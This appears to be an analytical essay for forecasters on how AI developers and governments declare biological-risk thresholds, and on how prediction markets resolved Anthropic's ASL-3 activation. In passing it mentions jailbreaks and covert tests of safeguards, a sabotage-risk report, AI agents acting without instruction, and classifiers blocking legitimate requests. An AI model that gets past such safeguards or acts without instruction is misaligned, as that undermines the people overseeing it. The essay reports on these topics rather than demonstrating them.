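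General assessments also go out of date quickly. In March 2025, the US National Academies, which advise the government but are not part of it, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. They concluded that existing tools could design simple structures such as toxins but could not design a new virus. Eleven months later, Bengio and colleagues described a model that had generated a significantly modified virus from scratch. The virus infects only bacteria. To decide whether the newer result overturns the older conclusion, a question writer would have to define how different a virus must be to count as new.

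The delay is often longer than that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, including government officials. One participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022. If a question about current models resolves on an assessment based on such old research, the answer may be about models that few people still use.

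Intelligence assessments are harder still to use. The US intelligence community's public annual threat assessment deals mainly with hostile states and armed groups, and does not rate commercial AI models. Several agencies have to agree on its wording, which tends to favour words such as "probably" over a plain yes or no. Bengio and colleagues add that data on how states use AI for biological or chemical weapons is often classified. A question writer could ask whether the next assessment will mention AI and biological weapons in the same passage, which would be easy to check but would provide only weak evidence.

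Some of these publications may never have a new edition. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats because a 2023 presidential order required it. The same order commissioned the National Academies' study. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a question that depends on a new edition of either could resolve NO for reasons unrelated to biology.

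### Laws that require developers to report

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report some information, but much of it goes to officials and not to the public.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a developer makes a materially false statement about such risks, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

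This gives some legal force to what developers say in their system cards. Their ratings are still not government findings, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Misuse by a customer counts only if harm has actually resulted from a catastrophic risk, so a developer that blocked someone's attempt to get help with a weapon would not have to report it. A question on whether "a biological incident will be reported under SB 53" could therefore resolve NO even after many attempts. If a report is filed, the person resolving the question might not see it, because the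 state's public-records law does not cover these reports and the annual summaries that the office is to publish from 2027 will be anonymised.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new state office that would publish annual reports. The act takes effect in January 2027, so nothing has been published under it yet that forecasters could use to resolve a question.

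The EU has the strongest powers of inspection. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those they must always assess. Those who follow the code send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model but have to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

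A fine would resolve a question about whether the Commission had fined a developer. It would be much weaker evidence about biological risk, since the developer might have broken a paperwork rule. The absence of a fine would be even weaker evidence, because regulators often settle their concerns in private.

US federal arrangements are mostly voluntary. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that President Trump and technology executives agreed on 29 September 2026 on safety standards that include independent audits, and that Trump planned a ten-person oversight board. The accord covers both biosecurity and cybersecurity, according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out that the accord states no consequences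 for companies that ignore it. An audit could still give forecasters a new source on biology if someone publishes it.

Federal agencies have also asked developers to report incidents. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists notifying the government among ten voluntary practices. The agencies define an incident as a significant action that an AI agent takes without instruction from its operator or an attacker, so the definition doesn't cover a person deliberately using a model to plan a biological attack.

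The table shows who can force each kind of document into existence and how much of it a resolver could expect to read.

| Document | Who can compel it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI or UK AISI test of an unreleased model | Developers take part voluntarily | What the agency chooses to publish |
| GAO investigation | Congress, by law or through a committee | Usually a report, sometimes weeks after its date |
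| Developer's risk summary under SB 53 | California's attorney general, through the courts | The summary, with redactions |
| Incident report under SB 53 | California's attorney general, through the courts | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| Incident report under the RAISE Act | New York's attorney general, through the courts | Annual reports by the new state office |
| Model report under the EU code | The European Commission, under the AI Act | At most a summary |

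Congress can also subpoena a company's test results, and a judge can order a company to hand over documents in a lawsuit. Either could reveal an internal biological rating that the company never published. But nobody can predict when that will happen, and a court may seal the documents.

### Secret standards and changing names

A government may make a determination that forecasters want and then keep it secret. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. A model that meets a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to the model before they release it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that "covered frontier model" has no public definition.

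*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US government's tests of AI models are voluntary and concern hacking. The White House finalised its framework for the tests in August, but on 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text still had not been released. If the government began testing models for biological risk under a similarly unpublished framework, a question on whether a model had met the federal threshold would have a definite answer, but the resolver couldn't obtain it.

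Agencies have good reasons to withhold details about biology. Bengio and colleagues warn that researchers who run or publish a study of AI help with weapons may inadvertently break national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore often measure how much AI helps with harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Some participants in the 2025 expert meeting suggested publishing the main findings and sharing sensitive details through protected channels. That would suit forecasters, since a resolver needs only the conclusion.

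Name changes are a more ordinary problem. Trump has told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so a search of federal websites for new findings on "AI uplift" could miss the latest guidance. Sehwag dates Scale's agreement with CAISSI to February 2025, when the centre still had its original name. The group that links such institutes across countries has also changed its name, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If a question names a body without adding "or its successor", a name change may leave the question without a resolution source even though the same staff are still publishing.

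### Are government sources more independent?

One reason to trust a government over a developer is that it has less money at stake. NIST doesn't sell AI models, so it loses no revenue if one turns out to be dangerous, and it doesn't pay for the safeguards. A public body may also have classified knowledge of what attackers are trying to do. GAO's covert tests were even more independent, because GAO didn't rely on the companies for special access and none of them could prepare.

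However, most testing before release depends on the developer. In the Kimi K3 comparison, NIST tested closed US models with their system-level safeguards disabled, which normally requires the company's cooperation. An agency may worry that publishing a damaging verdict will lose it access to the next model. Officials without their own data may also repeat the developers' data, as with the uplift evidence in the *International AI Safety Report*. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reviewed that report before publication, although the writers decided what to do with their comments.

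Governments also have interests that can affect what they publish. The summary of NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* begins with DeepSeek's lag behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which promotes American business, and its role under the administration's AI Action Plan includes collaborating with leading American developers. These ties don't make its measurements wrong, and in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was the strongest Chinese model it had tested and did well in mathematics and software engineering. But a forecaster should expect it to be more willing to publish bad news about a Chinese model than about an American one.

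Government findings can also lack independence. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves nobody outside the process able to catch mistakes, and recommends bringing in federally funded research centres that don't rely on developers for money. This is close to the usual objection to developers' own ratings.

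Government bodies have no commercial stake in the findings, but they still depend on developers for access and evidence. Their findings are most valuable when officials have run the experiment themselves and published enough for others to see what they did. UK AISI's work on novices and jailbreaks comes closest to this in biology, but it does not include ratings of individual models.

That is also the main reason no agency appears to have contradicted a developer's rating. To do so, an agency would have to apply the company's own threshold, such as OpenAI's High or Anthropic's CB-1, and publish a different conclusion about the same model. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted safeguards as a precaution, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk, but they make no determination of their own. GAO's results cast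 doubt on how well safeguards work, which is separate from how capable a model is. Agencies rarely issue such ratings, so forecasters should not take their silence as agreement with the developers.

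## How judgment and incentives shape a declaration

Public bodies rarely rate individual models, so most questions about biological thresholds resolve on the developer's own decision. That decision takes judgment, because no test score settles it. Staff choose the tests, decide how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities, and compare the results with a threshold written in ordinary language. The people who sign off also know the downsides of each answer for the company.

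### Where discretion enters

Developers exercise some of their discretion before running any biology test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the company activated ASL-3, required full testing of a new model only if it was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through it. That meant either a gain on automated tests equivalent to four times the effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in getting more out of a model. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order full testing at any time. Otherwise, Anthropic could release a new Claude model without making a new determination.

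The threshold also left room for judgment. In a footnote, Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for these weapons. It kept a list of specific capabilities that would trigger stronger protections, but considered the list sensitive and planned to share it only with organisations such as AI safety institutes. Under the public version, Anthropic compared what a person with a basic scientific education, enough money and up to a year could achieve with the model to what they could have achieved with the online resources of 2023. It acknowledged that this comparison is hard to make in practice. Outsiders without access to the list would therefore have difficulty checking Anthropic's verdict.

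Testers also decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, or elicitation. If they stop early, a capable model can look safe. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some tests under its first policy lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. The first policy had also called for devoting 1% of computing power to elicitation and keeping a sixfold safety buffer below the threshold. Anthropic dropped both requirements in October 2024 because fixed methods go out of date and nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Those are fair scientific reasons, but the change also removed figures that outsiders could have held the company to.

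Scoring is a further choice. Whether GPT-6 Astra passed one of its biology tests depended on how OpenAI counted refusals.

### What "cannot rule out" requires

In the same revision of October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic set out four parts to that case:

- The company had to identify the most likely and most serious routes to harm.
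- It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
- It had to show that researchers with an attacker's realistic resources could not get sufficiently useful results, even from a version without safety training.
- It had to forecast informally whether those results would still hold at the next round of testing.

Because Anthropic had to apply the stronger safeguards whenever it couldn't make this case, poor evidence of any kind made precautionary treatment more likely. Anthropic warned in another footnote that there could be "a substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule this out.

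Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

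Once a developer's quick tests can no longer distinguish models that have a capability from models that lack it, the developer will say "we cannot rule it out" almost automatically about every new model. Declaring "we judge that the model has this capability" requires positive evidence, which arrives slowly. Anthropic made this second kind of judgment about Claude Mythos 5.1 more than 15 months after it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.

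Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They also resolved ambiguities in the policy's wording and proposed changes to it, which the board had to approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic planned to have a third party check roughly once a year whether the company had followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

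### A determination based on 16 staff members

Anthropic has been most open about subjectivity when discussing a threshold outside biology. The threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

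METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes one such assessment in unusual detail. METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show it was below the threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

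The lowest answer on the survey was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 people chose it, their answers would be compatible with any probability from zero to just under 50%. Anthropic contacted the five people who initially chose a higher answer, but not those whose answers implied less risk. It reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, though one of them never directly answered the question. The survey named the safety level at stake in its title and stated in its opening that staff answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out.

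METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of those conversations. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but did not think the evidence in Anthropic's report was enough to establish this. It based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but allowed it without redactions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi similarly accepted the release but argued that the system for deciding on it had broken down, and rated every other developer's system as worse.

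Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* explains that, to keep its compliance from depending on a subjective determination, the company would write such reports to the standard required above AI R&D-4 for all future frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic had taken the same approach with ASL-3. METR did not review the biological sections of the Risk Report, so its criticisms don't directly apply to them. But wherever tests stop being informative, a forecaster should expect the company to do what a declaration would require without settling whether to make one.

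### Reasons to declare late, or never

A developer's clearest reason to delay a declaration is what it would then have to do. Under the 2025 policy, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not provide, even through temporary substitutes, the company would have had to withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also have had to pause the training of comparable models until its security was good enough. For the levels above ASL-3, some of the safeguards it had in mind might have been impossible for one company to build. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this as a reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026, saying the old version had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached the higher thresholds. This admission is the best evidence that the incentive exists, although it also helped Anthropic justify dropping its commitment to pause.

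The pressure was much weaker at ASL-3. When Anthropic activated those protections, it expected the classifiers to add only moderate computing costs, and it later described the overall cost to the company as reasonable. Its willingness in May 2025 to act early is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a threshold with more expensive consequences.

Safeguards also turn away paying customers. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its classifiers might occasionally block legitimate requests. In August 2026 it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology blocks, apparently under commercial pressure, but left the rating unchanged.

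There is less evidence about regulation and liability, and no developer appears to have said publicly that legal exposure changed a biological rating. The 2025 policy committed Anthropic to notifying a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2 protections, and a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer could later quote a written determination. A cautious lawyer might well prefer a declaration to say "we cannot rule out" that a model has a capability rather than "we judge that it has" it. But California's SB 53 penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers a reason not to deny a capability that they believe a model has.

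Competition can shorten safety testing. Journalist Garrison Lovely's article on the release of Claude Opus 4, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Obsolete, 2025), cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. An unnamed senior safety researcher at a leading company had told Lovely in 2024 that voluntary rules work only until companies get close to human-level AI, when competitive pressure takes over.

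Rushed testing leaves thin evidence, which should lead to more precautionary declarations if a developer has to prove that a model is safe, but fewer declarations if it declares only on positive evidence of danger.

### Reasons to declare early

Anthropic said it acted early because it wanted to practise. One ASL-3 security measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. The weights are very large files, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out and would be easier to catch. Anthropic found that building these limits required working out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect other problems. A company that waited until it was sure it needed the safeguards would have to learn this under pressure.

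Declaring early can also earn praise. Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, published Teran's approving commentary, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran listed best practices that other developers could copy, beginning with OpenAI's decision to classify the product as High without definitive evidence, but still wanted to see how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks. A company risks little by making a precautionary declaration if experts reward it and nobody can show that it was mistaken.

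A more cynical explanation is advertising, since customers can take a warning that a model is dangerous as a sign that it is powerful. Lovely quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, telling *TIME* that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to try to make a virus like the one that causes COVID. The interview appeared on launch day, so readers heard about the danger and the product together. That timing is weak evidence of an advertising motive, because any company has to explain new safeguards when it introduces them. Anthropic also published results that made the model look less impressive, including critical failures by every participant in its planning trial.

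Anthropic says it had also expected to use the evidence from a crossed threshold to urge governments and other companies to act. This didn't work well because its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A developer that wants to persuade a government therefore has a reason to make a firm determination, though it can get practice and praise by adopting safeguards as a precaution.

### The security amendment of 14 May 2025

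Eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard's requirement to protect model weights from theft by people inside the company. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders".

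The amendment's effect depends on the definition of "sophisticated". Anthropic applied the word to any insider, regardless of skill, who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. After the amendment, the standard covered theft by employees without such access. Anthropic did not publish how many employees were in each group.

Anthropic defended the change by pointing to its CBRN-3 scenarios, in which large numbers of people get access to an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak more likely than theft to give them that access. It also thought that relatively few employees could steal the weights and that they did not significantly affect the risk. Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision, recorded it in a public log and published a marked-up copy of the text. When it activated the protections, it also promised to keep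 improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

One reasonable objection is that outside hackers often take over employees' accounts, so a company that is not protected against its own privileged staff may not be well protected against criminals either. Another is that a single theft could put an unguarded model in many hands if the thief passed it on. The timing also raises the suspicion that Anthropic's security in May met the new standard but would not have met the old one, though nothing public establishes this. The policy allowed temporary measures while the company caught up, and Anthropic might have noticed an unrealistic requirement as it prepared for the launch. In a comment under his article, Lovely called this change more significant than the one he had written about.

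The amendment shows that a developer can make a declaration easier to issue by changing what the declaration commits it to. Someone who wrote a question on 13 May about whether Anthropic would activate ASL-3 would have seen the question resolve YES nine days later, but under a narrower standard than the one they had read.

### The dispute over defining ASL-4

In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Lovely argued that the company had released a model under ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4, and had dropped the promise without drawing attention to it.

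A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Since October 2024, "ASL" had referred to a set of safeguards rather than a class of models. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, citing the requirement for board approval. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely updated the article but maintained that the original promise had been more specific, because it also covered the tests that would show when a model was approaching ASL-4.

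The policy documents support part of each account. By May 2025 Anthropic had defined CBRN-4, the biological capability that it expected to require ASL-4, but it promised only "more information" about the safeguards in a future update. On 31 March, more than seven weeks before the launch, it had formally dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests, saying that capabilities don't come neatly grouped into levels. The changelog at the end of the policy explains this, but the summary on Anthropic's website for that date doesn't mention it.

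A reader commenting under the article suggested that Anthropic had not technically broken its original promise, which was to define ASL-4 by the time it *reached* ASL-3. The company had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold and was only treating the model as if it had. Other commitments may also depend on a firm determination, which gives developers another reason to prefer precautionary wording.

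### A simple model of the decision

A forecaster can put the model's abilities and the company's behaviour into one formula:

P(declare) = *q* · *a* + (1 − *q*) · *b*

Here *q* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *a* is the chance that the company declares if the model has crossed it, and *b* is the chance that the company declares if the model hasn't. Suppose *q* is 0.5, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.3. The chance of a declaration is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

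Most public discussion before a launch is about *q*, since people use test scores to guess how capable the model is. But incentives change *a* and *b*, and their effect can be just as large. The figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | *q* | *a* | *b* | P(declare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| The model looks more capable, with the same incentives | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
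| A declaration would force an expensive pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| The safeguards are ready and the company wants to practise | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.825 |
| The question requires a firm determination | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

The effect of *q* on the forecast depends on the gap between *a* and *b*. At the starting point the gap is 0.5, so raising *q* by 10 percentage points raises the forecast by 5 points. If a company has already decided to apply the safeguards to its next model whatever the tests show, *a* and *b* are both close to 1 and *q* has little effect. Anthropic was near that position before it launched Opus 4.

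The first and last rows of the table concern the same model and company, but the question in the first row is whether the company will apply the safeguards, and the question in the last is whether it will state that the model has the capability. A forecaster should estimate *a* and *b* separately for each wording.

Developers' past conduct gives some idea of the right values, but each company has made only a handful of these decisions and has often changed its rules between them. The formula also treats "truly crossed" as a yes-or-no fact, although a threshold that depends on a word such as "significantly" may not have a clear boundary. If the resolution criteria set a deadline, *a* and *b* must count only declarations made by then. A company that is certain to declare eventually could still have a low *a* for a question that closes next month.

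### When forecasters know the answer or can change it

Many people learn about a declaration before the public does. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic shared summaries of its capability reports with ordinary staff and sent the full reports to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deploying a model. Outside testers may have access to a model for weeks before its release. Journalists get advance briefings, and these can leak. Lovely reports that on the morning of 22 May 2025, *TIME* published its article about the ASL-3 protections too early, took it down, and restored it shortly after Anthropic's announcement. Anyone who saw the first version could have traded on it.

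OpenAI dismissed an employee who had used its confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, according to a *WIRED* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not identify the employee or the trades. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. The firm relied on signs such as the age of the account and the size of the bet, which don't prove that an insider was involved.

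In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with making more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. They allege that he used the company's unpublished data on the most-searched people of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, brought a separate civil case. Google said he had found the material with a tool available to all employees (OPB, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, 2026). If that is right, a company's announcement can have as many potential insiders as the company has employees.

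None of these cases is known to involve a biological rating, and all concern people who allegedly knew an answer early. Trading on that knowledge is unfair to other traders, but it usually moves the price towards the correct answer. Outcome manipulation, in which a trader changes the answer, is worse for a forecasting question because the announcement can then stop reflecting the model.

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, 2007) studies this problem in companies that run prediction markets for their own staff. It models traders who can also influence the event they are betting on, and analyses how much manipulation results and how it affects prices. Someone who holds 10,000 YES shares that pay $1 each if the event happens gains $2,000 on average by raising its probability by 20 percentage points. They will be tempted to do so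 if the gain outweighs the effort and the risk of being caught.

Forecasters can still be tempted to influence an event when their forecasts are scored without a market. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an honest forecaster who believes an event has probability *p* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 for an event at 50% and 0.0475 for one at 95%. A forecaster who can influence the event can therefore improve their expected score by pushing its probability toward 0 or 1 and forecasting accordingly.

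In *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009), Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo studied scoring rules under which a forecaster never gains by making the organiser's preferred outcome less likely. Such rules exist, but in the worst case the organiser has to pay out more than under an ordinary rule, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

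Their approach is hard to apply to safety declarations. The organiser of a question about a biological threshold would want the declaration to be accurate, but can only reward forecasters according to whether it is made. A rule that removed any reward for suppressing a warning could still give forecasters a reason to encourage a false one.

A chief executive is unlikely to let a bet decide whether to rate a model as dangerous, because the decision is worth far more to the company than any market on it. Smaller details, such as Soulja Boy's deleted tweets, are more vulnerable to manipulation. An employee might be able to delay a system card past a question's closing date or replace "we judge" with "we treat", and either change could reverse the answer without affecting the safeguards.

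Platforms try to keep insiders out. Kalshi, a prediction market that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates, bars people from trading if they have material non-public information about an outcome or can influence it. In June 2026, ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) described the platforms as racing to curb insider trading. Enforcement mostly comes after the bet. That October, for example, Kalshi was examining a handful of small, well-timed bets on who would be the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026). As with a safety declaration, a few people decide on an appointment and others around them hear of it early. Sites that award only points give insiders less to gain, but they also have less reason to investigate who is forecasting.

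## One announcement, several verdicts: how markets resolved the ASL-3 activation

Anthropic published its announcement about Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. People who had bet on ASL-3 disagreed about whether the announcement settled their questions, even though anyone could read it. Several of those questions were on Manifold, where people trade in a play currency called mana (Ṁ).

On Manifold, anyone can write a question, and its author normally decides how it resolves. *Long list of AI questions*, a catalogue of forecasting questions, contrasts the site's "anything goes" attitude with Metaculus, which looks for explicit and rigorous questions. Manifold question writers often explain their rulings in the comments, so outsiders can see how they interpreted the announcement.

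All the markets used Anthropic's original September 2023 definition, in which ASL-3 refers to "systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with search engines or textbooks, or that show low-level autonomous capabilities. The market questions were therefore about a kind of model, while the May 2025 announcement was about a set of safeguards.

### A YES within a day

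Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, ran the Manifold market *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* (EOY means end of year). It would resolve YES "if in my best judgment this happened". Mowshowitz promised to give large weight to Anthropic's statements and to general consensus, but to overrule them if he felt strongly enough. The 2024 version, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2024 be dangerously ASL-3*, had resolved NO with 74 traders. In January 2025 the new market stood at 53% with 49 traders, according to a copy of its Manifold page, and it eventually had 60.

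Mowshowitz resolved the market YES on 23 May, the day after the announcement. One trader, who had put Ṁ50 on NO, pointed to Anthropic's caveat that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and took the market to be about whether a model would have ASL-3 capabilities, not whether Anthropic would apply ASL-3 safety measures. Eric Neyman asked Mowshowitz to address this point and thought there was not yet enough evidence for YES. Mowshowitz replied that if Anthropic had to deploy the precautions, the model was ASL-3, because "that's how actual danger works".

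The reply has some force, because a developer that can't show a model is safe has to act on the possibility that it isn't. Someone choosing safeguards may not care much whether a model is dangerous or just hasn't been shown to be safe. But Anthropic had planned this precaution in advance, so the activation was weaker evidence of danger than "had to" suggests.

The definition in the market's text also favours the objectors, since it describes a system's effect on the risk of misuse. But traders had accepted when they bet that Mowshowitz would use his own judgment, which favours him. He could also have resolved the market to a percentage, though he had reserved that option for genuine uncertainty and set a high bar for using it.

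This market could have resolved YES on grounds unrelated to biology. Mowshowitz took "low-level autonomous capabilities" to mean that reasonable people would be tempted to give the model real tasks with something at stake, so a model that was only good at programming might have qualified.

### An announcement "without hedging"

A Manifold user called cash wrote a much stricter question, *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*. It required Anthropic or its leadership to assert before the end of 2025, "clearly, credibly, and without hedging", that one of its systems was ASL-3. Otherwise it would resolve NO on 1 January 2026.

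After the activation, cash planned to resolve YES the next morning unless someone objected, quoting Anthropic's statement that it had activated the ASL-3 standards. A trader called theincredibleholk objected, quoting the same caveat that had come up on Mowshowitz's market. Cash agreed that the caveat was significant hedging and decided to wait until Anthropic made a final determination about Opus 4.

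The wording supports that decision. Anthropic said outright that it had switched on the protections but hedged on whether the model needed them, and cash's question was about the model. If nobody had objected overnight, the market would have resolved YES against its own criteria.

The price changed a good deal over the year:

- In April 2025, before the announcement, it was 72% with 27 traders, according to an earlier copy on Manifold.
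- On 24 May, two days after the announcement, it was 93%.
- In July it was 89% with 36 traders, as another copy on Manifold shows.
- Later in the year it was 37%, according to *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

The fall to 37% is consistent with traders having hoped for a firm determination and then seeing the deadline approach without one. It doesn't indicate a fall in the estimated danger, since Anthropic's models were improving throughout.

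No available copy of the market shows how it resolved. The strongest late evidence for YES was the Claude Opus 4.5 system card from November 2025, in which Anthropic wrote that it had "determined ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate". That wording is firmer than May's, but the decision was still about which safeguards to use. On a strict reading, the question should have resolved NO unless Anthropic made a plainer statement before the end of the year.

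### One author, five markets

Another user, Hedgehog, ran five related markets and had to apply the same announcement to each. Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3*, which had 12 traders, had the longest wait before resolution. A disclosure from any credible research institution counted if it explicitly mentioned the ASL framework. The answer would be the quarter in which the model finished training, and Hedgehog would wait six months before resolving in case an older model turned out to have qualified first.

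On 25 May, Hedgehog started the six-month countdown and provisionally counted Opus 4. The model would no longer count if Anthropic decided during those six months that it was only ASL-2. Hedgehog had designed the delay to catch older models, but it also gave Anthropic time to reverse its decision. The market resolved on 24 November to "Other", meaning a quarter that nobody had added to the list of answers.

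The six-month delay protected traders against a hasty ruling, but it also allowed the question to be resolved simply because Anthropic had not retracted its announcement. The criteria required a disclosure that a system *qualified*. Anthropic had not made that disclosure in May, and six months without a retraction would not amount to one.

Hedgehog was stricter about Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, which asked whether the first such system would qualify because of misuse risks rather than autonomy. The market had 21 traders and stood at 90% before the announcement. Resolution required a "clear public disclosure by Anthropic" that the company had trained a model and found it to qualify. When a trader asked whether the May announcement was enough, Hedgehog called it "a bit dicey, but I think not yet".

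However, Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies*, with 13 traders, used the same sentence about a clear public disclosure. On 25 May, Hedgehog planned to resolve this market to the date when Opus 4 finished training. Traders would estimate that date in a poll, which Hedgehog would delay for three months in case Anthropic reversed its provisional finding. Hedgehog, who wrote both markets, therefore leaned towards counting Opus 4 in this one and against counting it in the other, despite applying the same criteria to the same announcement.

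After Opus 4.5 came out, Hedgehog wrote on Manifold on 24 November that Anthropic's system cards were "fairly confusing" about which models had qualified, but that Opus 4.5 qualified "significantly more clearly than prior models". Hedgehog gave traders 24 hours to object before resolving the misuse market on that basis. The evidence was the sentence about ASL-3 safeguards being appropriate, in the section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

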